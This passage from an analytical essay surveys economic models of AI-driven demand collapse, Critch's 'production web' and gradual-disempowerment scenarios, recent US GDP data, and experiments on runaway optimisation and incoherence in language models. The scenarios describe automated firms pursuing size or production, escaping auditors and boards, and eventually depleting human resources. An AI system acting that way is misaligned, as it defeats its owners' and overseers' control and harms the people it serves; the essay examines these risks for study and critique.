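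The outcome also depends on what happens to the money that owners save. In Imas's basic model it goes unspent, because he sets investment to zero. He then adds investment, starting with an economy that invests 15 per cent of its output. After wages collapse, investment would have to exceed 50 per cent of output to keep output at 100. Interest rates would normally fall until firms were willing to borrow and invest that much, but there is a limit to how low rates can go. If rates reach that limit first, output drops to about 37 and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion.

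Imas considers investment of more than 50 per cent unrealistic unless there are many other profitable things to invest in. In the example with 100 machines, there always are, because each new machine is as productive as the last. The economy can reinvest everything and still earn 10 per cent. Imas's doubt is reasonable for an economy in which new machines need human operators. But wages collapse in his example because AI can do nearly all the work, and such an AI could presumably operate the new machines too. That would remove one of the main reasons to expect returns on investment to fall.

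Even without human buyers, growth depends on what the owners of the machines want. For example, a coconut harvester that makes more harvesters is no use to owners who already have enough coconuts and never expect to want anything else. They would need a further aim to have a reason to want more harvesters, such as going to Mars or having a larger fortune than their neighbours.

Imas answers the question in his title with "Probably not." He expects people to keep some jobs that depend on physical presence, trust or legal requirements, and he expects rich people to find new things to buy, as earlier generations did with air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments would also have time to respond, for instance with a public investment fund that paid dividends to every citizen. He thinks weak demand could slow growth but is unlikely to reverse it. He adds that GDP is a poor guide to welfare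 in this case, since people who lost their main source of income could suffer badly while the economy kept growing.

### Firms that can see the problem and automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competing firms might not hold back from AI layoffs even if they could foresee a collapse in demand.

Suppose seven identical firms sell the same product. A human worker costs 100 dollars per task and an AI costs 30, so automating a task saves 70 dollars. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage from other jobs or benefits. Workers spend half their income on this product, so the industry loses 35 dollars in sales. The seven firms share the market equally, so the automating firm loses only 5 dollars of those sales and its rivals lose the other 30.

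Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Let the cost of fitting AI into the business rise steadily from nothing for the easiest task to 100 dollars for the hardest. If *α* is the share of tasks that a firm automates, it will stop when

70 − 5 − 100*α* = 0,

which gives 65 per cent. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the full loss of 35 dollars and stop at 35 per cent. With the agreement, each firm's profit would be about 6.10 dollars per task higher than if nobody had automated anything. Without it, the gain is only about 1.60 dollars. Every firm can see this coming, but one that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would save less on wages.

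In this example, firms still gain from automating. They would lose if workers spent all their income on the product and couldn't replace any lost wages, because each automated task would then save 70 dollars but eliminate 100 dollars of sales. If AI were also easy to integrate everywhere, and there were enough firms that each bore only a small share of the loss, they would all automate everything and end up 30 dollars per task worse off.

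A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would support people's spending, but in this model it would not change a firm's incentive to automate, because the firm gets the same extra sales either way. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals (30 dollars in the first example), would solve the problem.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their assumptions of one industry, one period and identical firms as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse. But they also assume that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, which makes the problem look bigger. An extension relaxes this assumption. If integrating AI costs nothing, automation stops reducing total sales in the first example once owners spend at least half of their profits in the industry. In the second example, automation reduces total sales even if owners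 spend all of their profits there. The model also has no machine makers, so a firm that used its profits to buy robots from another firm would not add to anyone's sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show up, and that they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis in progress.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy, in what Chen calls a stress test rather than a forecast. Suppose people consume 80 per cent of their income from work and 20 per cent of their income from capital. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, consumption falls from 56 to 38 per cent of output. Investment or government spending then has to rise by 18 per cent of output to fill the gap. If it doesn't, sales fall short of expectations, profit margins shrink,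 and firms replace still more workers to save money.

Chen describes three possible outcomes. New kinds of work might appear quickly enough to protect labour's share of income, or the share might settle at a lower level. In the third outcome, AI improves faster than a certain threshold and the share falls to zero. But the short proof in the main text doesn't support that threshold. In its formula for stability, a stronger tendency to automate makes the labour share more stable, but Chen concludes the opposite. He leaves the full derivation to an online appendix, which somebody should check before relying on the result.

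Other models find that giving workers a larger share of income reduces output in the long run. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), new jobs can raise labour's eventual share from about 40 to 60 per cent. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so the economy saves less, builds less capital and eventually produces slightly less. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case in which heavy automation reduces the capital stock, but it warns against blaming a shortage of demand, because automation in that case also makes capital wear out faster and leaves fewer production workers to use it.

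Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the money owners save. Moving income from workers to owners reduces output if nobody spends those savings, but can increase it if they pay for machines. Either can happen, depending on interest rates and on whether firms have anything worth building.

### Who would pay for the machines?

Automation could also falter because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement and their savings pay for the economy's machines. When software starts to last longer, programmers are in demand at first because their work keeps its value. Later, firms can rely on the huge stock of old code, so programmers' wages fall. Programmers then save less, and the economy can no longer maintain its machines.

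In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have decades to notice the problem.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation would stop needing workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machines. An economy reaches "automation breakaway" when savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain and keep expanding the automated system.

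Edhan and Hellman prove that, in their model, automation can become better able to finance itself even while it reduces output, because it moves income towards people who save more. In a made-up economy, capital earns 30, artificial labour earns 20 and workers earn 50. Owners receive the income from capital and artificial labour and save 40 per cent of it, while workers save 10 per cent of theirs. If the automation programme needs 25 of investment, it requires the owners' savings of 20 and all 5 of the workers' savings. Further automation is then so inefficient that output drops from 100 to 95, with capital earning 30, artificial labour 35 and workers 30. Owners now save 26, which covers the whole programme.

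Reaching breakaway need not make workers poorer. Building more artificial labour reduces total wages if it is a close substitute for human labour, but raises them if it is a poor substitute. Breakaway also concerns only where the money for investment comes from, so an economy that no longer needed workers' savings might still need workers as customers.

### Can an AI be a buyer?

Luxemburg's objection assumes that only people can want things. Steven Byrnes disputes this in a 2025 LessWrong post, where he argues that economics courses make people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. When a human population grows, it produces more and buys more, so it doesn't run out of customers. Byrnes expects the same of a growing population of AGIs, which could grow much faster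 because factories would build them.

A commenter replied that people are capable of final consumption, meaning they want some things for reasons other than making more money later. He asked how an AI would do that.

Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. In the first, AGIs want films, cars and smartphones, as people do. They would work, earn money and spend it, and their economy could grow as the human one has. In the second, they want to complete ambitious projects instead, such as curing cancer, building quantum computers or constructing "galaxy-scale paperclip factories". Byrnes thinks that this changes nothing important. Jeff Bezos made his money from Amazon and spends about 2 billion dollars of it a year on his rocket company. If everybody spent their spare cash on rockets instead of films, firms would make different things, but the economy wouldn't collapse.

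The critic said that whether demand is final depends on the intention behind the spending, not the type of good. People who spend their own money on rockets without seeking a financial return cause no problem. But if all the major listed companies announced that they were putting all their funds into rockets, banks and investors would have to revalue those companies, and the economy would collapse. An AI that runs a company ordinarily spends its owners' money, and they bear the gains and losses. To treat the AI as a source of final demand in its own right, Byrnes would have to show that it could spend independently of its owners.

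Byrnes thought this was only a question of accounting. He suggested that where slavery was legal, the food given to slaves presumably counted as an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. If a legally different system that worked the same way replaced slavery, the food would count as final consumption and GDP would jump, although nobody would be growing or eating more. He would rather ask how many AGIs there will be and what they will be doing.

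Byrnes is right that buyers don't have to want what people usually want. If one AI owns power stations and wants paperclips, and another owns a steelworks and wants rockets, the first can sell electricity to the second and buy steel with the proceeds. They can go on trading and expanding without any human buyers.

The example works only because the AIs in it own things, which is the point the critic asked Byrnes to defend. A growing human population has money to spend because people own their own labour, but an AI's earnings belong to whoever owns the AI. Byrnes's thought experiments assume that AGIs have money as well as desires, so the experiments show what would follow if AIs could spend for themselves, but not that AIs will ever be able to.

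The critic is also right that intentions are more than an accounting matter, because they affect when the spending stops. A company that builds rockets for sale will stop when nobody orders any. A billionaire who loves rockets may carry on at a loss until he gets bored or runs out of money, but a paperclip maximiser would not stop out of boredom.

The stock market example is less convincing because it equates a fall in share prices with a fall in production. Investors would lose heavily if companies spent everything on rockets that would never earn a return, but the firms that make engines and steel would be very busy until the money ran out.

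Even if AI spending always followed the owners' wishes, production would be tied only to what the owners wanted. If a few people received nearly all the income, the economy could grow by building their rockets while others went hungry. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should aim at whatever people choose to buy. This objective would price goods used inside production at zero, so a chain of machines that only made more machines would add nothing to it, however fast the chain grew. The two AIs' paperclips and rockets would count only if people bought them. The rule would still not help people who had no money to spend.

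## How production could drift from human needs without a single maximiser

An economy can in principle grow with very few human buyers, as long as the owners of the machines keep investing. Hardly anybody wants such an economy, and most owners would presumably object if they saw one coming. Several writers have tried to explain how it might come about anyway, through a long series of decisions that each make sense to the firm taking them.

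### Alexander's battery company

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve human life, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

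The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change is good for profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials from one automated firm to another. If the same happened everywhere, the economy would still open mines, build factories and grow, but Alexander thinks it would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

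Most of these changes leave production tied to human demand. A factory full of robots still makes batteries for the mother because she pays for them. Production loses that tie only when a business has neither human customers nor human owners.

Alexander wasn't sure that this could happen. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but every company should eventually serve people, however indirectly. People also funded the first companies, so even if one company owns another, which owns a third, the chain of ownership should still end with a person. He calls people the "stockholders of last resort", though he presents this reasoning tentatively.

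Production could become detached from human demand by accident. For example, a mining-robot company and a steel company could expand indefinitely by trading robots for steel, without any other customers. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than 20 million dollars. Those algorithms only raised a price, though. Expanding production would require land and electricity, and the people who own these would presumably want something other than robots in return.

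Small errors could also add up along a supply chain. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a raw-material producer and the people it serves, with each layer slightly off target. If each layer delivered 99 per cent of what the next one wanted, and the losses compounded, people would get only about 37 per cent of what they wanted. In practice, a firm that receives the wrong steel complains or changes supplier, so errors should build up only where buyers can't detect them.

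Somebody could also create a non-human owner on purpose. A philanthropist might leave money to an automated charity that supports mathematics research for ever. Alexander thinks this would hardly matter, because if such owners held 0.1 per cent of all wealth, people would still direct the other 99.9 per cent. But that share could grow. If these owners spent little and their wealth grew by 8 per cent a year, while human wealth grew by 5 per cent because people spent more of their returns, they would own half of all wealth after about 245 years.

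Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build a whole economy around AI.

Bostrom had described an even emptier society in *Superintelligence*, one where nobody is left who can enjoy anything. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), he discussed a civilisation that keeps growing while it optimises away consciousness, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. In Alexander's economy, by contrast, people might still be alive, and some of the AI systems might enjoy what they produce.

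### The production web, stage by stage

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a longer story of this kind, which he called the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch and Russell revised it in *TASRA* (2023).

The scenario begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. One company then builds an engineering version that can improve the management software.

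Firms that don't automate fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the story, adds that firms automate one department at a time, without anyone planning to automate a whole company, and that executives who later try to bring back human oversight put their company at a disadvantage. In Critch and Russell's version, some companies insist on keeping human workers but can't match their rivals' prices, and almost every company ends up closing or becoming fully automated. Most people do well during this period, as goods get cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and some workers receive enough severance pay to retire.

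Fully automated firms negotiate faster than firms with people in them, so they prefer to deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight start trading with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these firms can supply everything they need. People have come to depend on the firms, which still sell them plenty of cheap goods but no longer need any input from them. Critch and Russell compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else and have to protect the trees to survive.

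Next, people lose the ability to supervise the firms. In the 2021 version, the firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Courts can't do much either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them.

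In the last stage, the firms no longer need to appease anyone. Less and less of what they do benefits people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. People then have to agree on when and how to stop them by force. Critch and Russell write that at best a shutdown leads to decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, and at worst there is a war or people die out before they organise a defence.

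Critch wrote three versions of the story to show that the order of events matters little. Firms automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, whoever is in front.

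Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending doesn't show that such an ending is likely. In a later essay, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put an additional 50 per cent chance on humanity gradually giving up control to AI and dying out as a result. This estimate is a personal judgement, and he didn't derive it from the stories.

### Why would the firms stop serving their owners?

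The last stage needs more explanation than Critch gives it. If food runs short, its price rises, and profit-seeking firms will grow more of it, provided people can pay. If shareholders are short of water, a firm that works for them should pay them a dividend or find them water instead of building another factory. So by the last stage, people must have lost either their money or their control of the firms.

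The production web scenario relies mainly on loss of control. In 2021, Critch described each firm's objective as roughly "maximizing production" in its industry, though more exactly it was a large set of numbers left over from training that nobody could interpret. In 2023, Critch and Russell replaced this with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software had learned by imitating business leaders.

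Either objective is enough for the scenario to work, but purely serving shareholders is not, because a firm that seeks profit only to pass it on will shrink when people stop buying. The production web therefore requires some misalignment inside the firms, though it need not be as strange as a desire for paperclips. Software that learned to pursue size from ambitious executives might be enough.

Competition could also weaken the owners' control even if the software does what they ask. Suppose a board takes a day to review each large deal, while rival firms' programs close deals in a minute. The directors let their own program close deals without review, because they would rather accept some decisions they dislike than lose the business. Every board might prefer that all firms kept their reviews, but any firm that did so alone would lose business. Growiec and Prettner expect the same pressure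 across the whole economy, because slow human decisions would hold back growth too much for people to keep making them.

### When people stop being the best customers

Kulveit and colleagues focus more on people losing their income, so their argument holds even if every AI does what its user asks. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work for less, most people lose that income unless governments or firms find another way to pay them.

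Firms have reasons to switch to AI besides saving on wages. They can copy a trained AI system quickly, whereas an accountant needs years of education. AI also has few equivalents of minimum wages or social security contributions. The switch speeds up when students and employers expect it, because they won't invest in skills they think AI will replace. Rising wages may be falsely reassuring. In an illustrative simulation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

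When people's incomes fall, they have less influence over what firms make. Suppose a builder owns a plot that could hold either flats or a data centre. Tenants would pay 1 million dollars a year for the flats, and an AI company would pay 800,000 for the data centre, so she builds the flats. If the tenants' incomes halve and they can offer only 500,000, she builds the data centre because it pays more, though she may like the tenants as much as before.

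An automated company may sell to rich people, or mostly to other automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make a growing share of spending decisions, and think that some may effectively own themselves. If so, firms seeking profit would increasingly make what AI systems order.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as they do now or better, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, which can happen even if their incomes don't fall. Even if the tenants can still pay 1 million dollars, the builder will choose the data centre if the AI company now offers 3 million. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so people might be unable to afford them even when entertainment costs almost nothing.

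People would normally turn to the government for help, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this remedy as well. A government listens to its citizens partly because they vote, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. AI could take over much of this work, and taxes on its profits could fund the state. The government might then resemble those funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal.

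On this view, redistribution would not solve the problem, because people would have enough to live on but would rely on a government that no longer needed them. The companies that gained most from automation could also use their profits to lobby against regulation.

Oil states offer some evidence that governments with independent revenue neglect their citizens, but they don't show that this is inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens. A country that starts with strong institutions may be able to keep them. Nobody can yet test the argument directly, because no government has replaced most of its taxpayers, officials and soldiers with AI.

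### How this differs from the paperclip case

If an AI has a hidden goal of making paperclips, its designers might find the mistake by examining the system, and switching it off in time would remove the danger. If the danger comes from a whole economy, there may be no such AI to find. Each firm's software could pass a reasonable inspection, and closing one firm would mostly send its customers to a rival. Critch therefore recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as giving individual AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

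A maximiser has reason to hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, whereas a production web would grow in the open over several years, while most people's lives improved. People would have more chances to stop it, but they would find it hard to agree on when to give up the benefits.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that an economy with many powerful AIs would continue to have many. Software is easy to copy and can run on every available computer, so they expect small differences in ability to grow, perhaps until one AI dominates the rest. They also suggest that a single AI whose goals had drifted might have reason to build a production web. Growiec and Prettner think people would still do badly even if several AIs prevented each other from dominating for a long time.

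### What the American figures show

Household consumption has been fairly stable at around 70 per cent of American GDP, according to official figures that Kulveit and colleagues consulted in December 2024. Figures for the third quarter of 2026, well into the AI investment boom, show no clear fall.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts economic growth at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent after inflation and 5.6 per cent in current dollars. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that consumer spending grew by 3.8 per cent after inflation. Consumer prices rose by 2.1 per cent, so consumption grew by about 6.0 per cent in current dollars, slightly faster than GDP. If consumption made up 70 per cent of GDP, its share would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the quarter. The Bureau of Economic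 Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth rate to 4.3 per cent, and a revision of that size could turn that small rise into a small fall.

Business investment grew much faster, at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent on the advance figures, its fastest growth since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 per cent and software by 9.6 per cent. These categories also include office laptops and payroll programs, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the growth came from AI.

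A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Consumer spending made up 70 per cent of GDP and grew 3.8 per cent, so it contributed about 2.7 percentage points. Computer equipment contributed about 0.37 points for every 1 per cent of GDP it made up. At a share of 2 per cent, for example, it would have contributed about 0.75 points, which is a lot for such a small category but much less than consumer spending contributed.

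Even 0.75 points would overstate the effect on American output, because GDP excludes imports, and imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods surged. If three quarters of the additional equipment came from abroad, only about 0.19 points would remain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also lists additions to unsold stock, especially in wholesale trade and manufacturing, as a main reason for the rise in total investment.

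In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), the chief US economist at Oxford Economics predicts that growth will depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending, driven by AI, defence and inventories.

Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent. Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building, which resembles the builder's choice between flats and a data centre. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) instead attributes the fall to high mortgage rates, and adds that housing investment has dropped in six of the last seven quarters. Both explanations could be right, because heavy borrowing for data centres can push up interest rates, but neither article measures how much of the fall data centres caused.

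### Why a boom is not yet a break

Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for what they do. On the day of the advance GDP estimate, shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell steeply after it reported disappointing results and higher capital spending. The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026) also reports that investors are still weighing the pace of AI investment against the returns. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, which is worth buying only if people see it and spend money, so its investors still have good reason to care about human customers.

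Those investors may be too optimistic. If too few customers appear, share prices will fall and many data centres will stand idle. That would show that demand still limits production.

A long fall in consumption as a share of GDP would be a warning, though not a conclusive one, because a society can invest heavily for decades to consume more later. A stable share would not be conclusive either, because a few very rich people could do most of the consuming while everyone else went without.

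Tracking what the new machines produce would give better evidence. Since the national accounts count every new data centre as investment, statisticians would need to measure how much of its computing power goes into things that people use, such as medical care or films, and how much goes into designing and running more data centres. A production web would be a plausible explanation if the share going into more data centres kept rising for many years, firms paid out less and less of their profits to human owners, and investment continued even though nobody expected to sell more to people.

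Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. It would also be useful to compare the prices of land and electricity with ordinary incomes, since this might show absolute disempowerment before total consumption did.

### Could ownership income replace wages?

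One reply to all these accounts is that people own the firms, so the profits belong to people even if machines do all the work. Whether this protects most people depends on how much of the firms they own.

A hypothetical economy of 100 households produces 100 units of output. Wages come to 60 units, split equally among the households, and profits come to 40. Ten rich households own 90 per cent of the firms. The other 90 households receive 54 units in wages and 4 in profits, a total of 58. AI then doubles output to 200 but cuts total wages to 10, which leaves 190 in profits. The 90 households now receive 9 units in wages and 19 in profits, a total of 28, which is less than half their earlier income.

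If those households had owned about 26 per cent of the firms instead of 10 per cent, they would still have 58. If everyone owned an equal share, they would have 180. Ownership can therefore replace wages if people acquire enough of it in time, which is hard for anyone who has already lost their income. Alexander suggests that governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares.

Owners must also be able to get their money out. A share in a company that reinvests all its profits for ever gives its owner money to live on only if she can sell it. So courts have to enforce her rights against the company's management, even if that management is a program. Alexander worried that a program instructed to maximise shareholder value might do so without keeping the shareholders alive.

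People could also lose influence while staying rich. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Suppose landowners receive 100 units of a national income of 1,000. Later, their rents double to 200, but new industries raise national income to 10,000. The landowners are richer, but their share has fallen from 10 to 2 per cent, and firms and politicians have less reason to please them. A broad investment fund would protect them better than land, as long as the new companies sell shares to the public.

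### Could governments redistribute the gains?

In the economy of 100 households, the rich households receive 171 units in profits after AI arrives. A tax of about 18 per cent on those profits would raise the 30 units needed to restore everyone else's income to 58. A country that AI makes much richer can easily afford to compensate the people who lose their wages.

The government has to be able to collect the tax, though. Alexander imagines an automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in bitcoin, rewards people for lending it computing power and has no offices or staff. A government could arrest the programmer but would struggle to close the service. Mines and data centres are much easier to tax because they can't move, although their owners can build the next ones in another country.

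Kulveit and colleagues think that taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own need wide international adoption, partly because a country that gives up growth to protect its citizens could fall behind countries that don't. They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They may be too pessimistic about a tax of 18 per cent, which need not slow growth much if AI investment is very profitable. Strict limits on what AI may do would be more expensive, so firms and governments would have more reason to evade them.

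The government also has to keep wanting to help people who contribute little to its budget. Elections give it a reason to, as long as they are fair and officials respect the results. Many rich countries already pay generous pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. But today's pensioners live alongside workers who expect to retire too and whose taxes pay for the police and the army. If AI replaced most of those workers, pensions would be a less reassuring precedent. Citizens have more bargaining power while firms and governments still need their labour, so it would probably be easier for them to secure a lasting claim on AI profits before wages collapse than afterwards.

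## Experiments that give language models something to maximise

A production web needs software that keeps expanding after people stop wanting more. Since 2025, researchers have looked for this behaviour in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. The researchers put a model in a simulation, give it a target and some resources, and record whether it stops when it should. Many of the published results come from models that their makers have since replaced several times, so a failure from early 2025 may be weak evidence of how models behave in late 2026.

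### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest experiment is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would choose. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which is meant to improve how robots behave, draws on hundreds of works for such questions, including Isaac Asimov's robot novels and popular books about AI. One could similarly ask a model what it would do if somebody told it to make as many paperclips as possible.

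A sensible answer would be only slightly reassuring, because the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes many copies of Bostrom's example and its moral. The question also presents the whole problem in one paragraph, whereas an AI running a paperclip factory would make a long series of small decisions about wire and electricity, and perhaps none of them would look like a choice about the fate of humanity.

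*Bioalignment* (2026) used 50 prompts to measure how far models favour biology as a source of solutions to future problems. Extra training on a few million words of text was enough to shift the answers of small models. But the paper lists as a limitation that nobody knows how a model's stated probabilities relate to its decisions, so the training may or may not have changed what the models would do.

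### Too many potatoes

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks in which taking as much as possible is a mistake. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps. At each step, the model was given a few numbers, chose how much to consume or harvest, and received a reward.

In the easiest task, the model had to eat enough potatoes to keep one bodily quantity close to a target while random shocks pushed it up and down. Both models mostly managed this. They did much worse with two quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then began to overfeed the second quantity and ended 227 points above the target. In another, it started eating five more units almost every time it fed that quantity. By the end it was consuming 325 units in a single step and had overshot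 the target by 10,978.

In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two goods, with each extra unit of a good adding less reward than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put all ten units into the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If the rewards were logarithmic, one more unit of the second good would have added about seven times as much reward as one more of the first. Models did better when told explicitly that balancing the goods would increase their reward, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one good in at least one run.

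In the last task, the models harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew faster when more were left in the ground. Neither model settled on a steady harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, while GPT-4o mini at one point cycled pointlessly through taking two, three and four.

Some of these runs resemble a paperclip maximiser only outwardly. A maximiser gets what it wants from every additional clip, whereas a model that consumes 10,000 units too many is doing badly by the only standard it has. The runaway sequence of 20, 25, 30, 35 also looks like a number pattern, which text predictors are good at continuing. A reworded abstract of *BioBlue* proposes this explanation, saying that models may increasingly copy their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. The explanation leaves open why the runaway behaviour happened only when there were several objectives.

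Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that the way developers train models contributes to this behaviour. If training adds up a model's scores for different goods, and every extra unit earns the same reward, a model can score as well by putting everything into one good as by balancing several. They suggest giving a smaller reward for each extra unit of the same good, which would make balance the best strategy.

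Deleting the record of the model's earlier actions halfway through a run would test the copying explanation. The tasks don't require that record, since the current numbers are enough to choose well. If the model went back to balancing, the problem would be a habit, which a factory owner could fix by restarting the software every night, though restarting would not help if an AI really wanted potatoes.

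We can't tell from the experiment how often these failures happen. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their raw logs, but the paper reports selected failures and no overall scores. They did most of the work during a hackathon of about a week. In a forum post, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they add that models usually don't recover once the runaway behaviour starts.

Newer evidence shows that long tasks can still go wrong suddenly. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built tasks in which they knew the true state of the simulated world at every step, then made the tasks longer or more complicated. The models succeeded consistently up to a point, after which one more step could make them fail. They lost track of the world first and then chose impossible actions. Stronger models reached this point later but still failed abruptly. This failure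 differs from the one in *BioBlue*, because a model that has lost track of its stock might order too little wire as easily as too much. The errors in *BioBlue* kept going in the same direction, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that their models did not merely get confused.

### A wrong goal or a mess?

A paperclip maximiser fails its owner in the same way every time. If real models fail differently each time, they are dangerous in a different way, and an economy run by them would go wrong differently too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

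error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the fraction of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a paperclip factory needs 100 kilograms of wire a day. One AI orders 110 kilograms every day. Its bias is 10, so its error is 100, and its incoherence is 0. A second AI orders 90 or 110 equally often. Its average order is right and its variance is 100, so its error is also 100, but its incoherence is 1. A third orders 100 or 120 equally often, so its squared bias and variance are both 100 and its incoherence is 0.5.

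The difference matters more over time. After 100 days, the first AI has bought 1,000 kilograms of wire that nobody needs. The second AI's errors mostly cancel out, so its total is typically off by only about 100 kilograms either way. Production is therefore much more likely to drift from demand if AI systems share a bias than if they make random mistakes. Random mistakes are worse where a single one can do great damage, such as at a chemical plant.

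Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for software they checked which tests the repaired code passed.)

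The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this by itself. So the researchers also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Combining several answers to the same question reduced incoherence, as expected, because random errors partly cancel.

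Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to the ways capable AI will fail.

### What the measure leaves out

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because its behaviour doesn't vary. A model's incoherence can also rise while its bias and variance both fall. Suppose an old AI's wire orders have a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 100, and a new one's have 4 and 16. Incoherence has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, but total error has fallen from 500 to 20. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes this point with a model whose bias is a millionth and whose variance is a thousandth. The model is highly incoherent because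 nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so little error that this gives no assurance that it won't pursue goals its users would hate.

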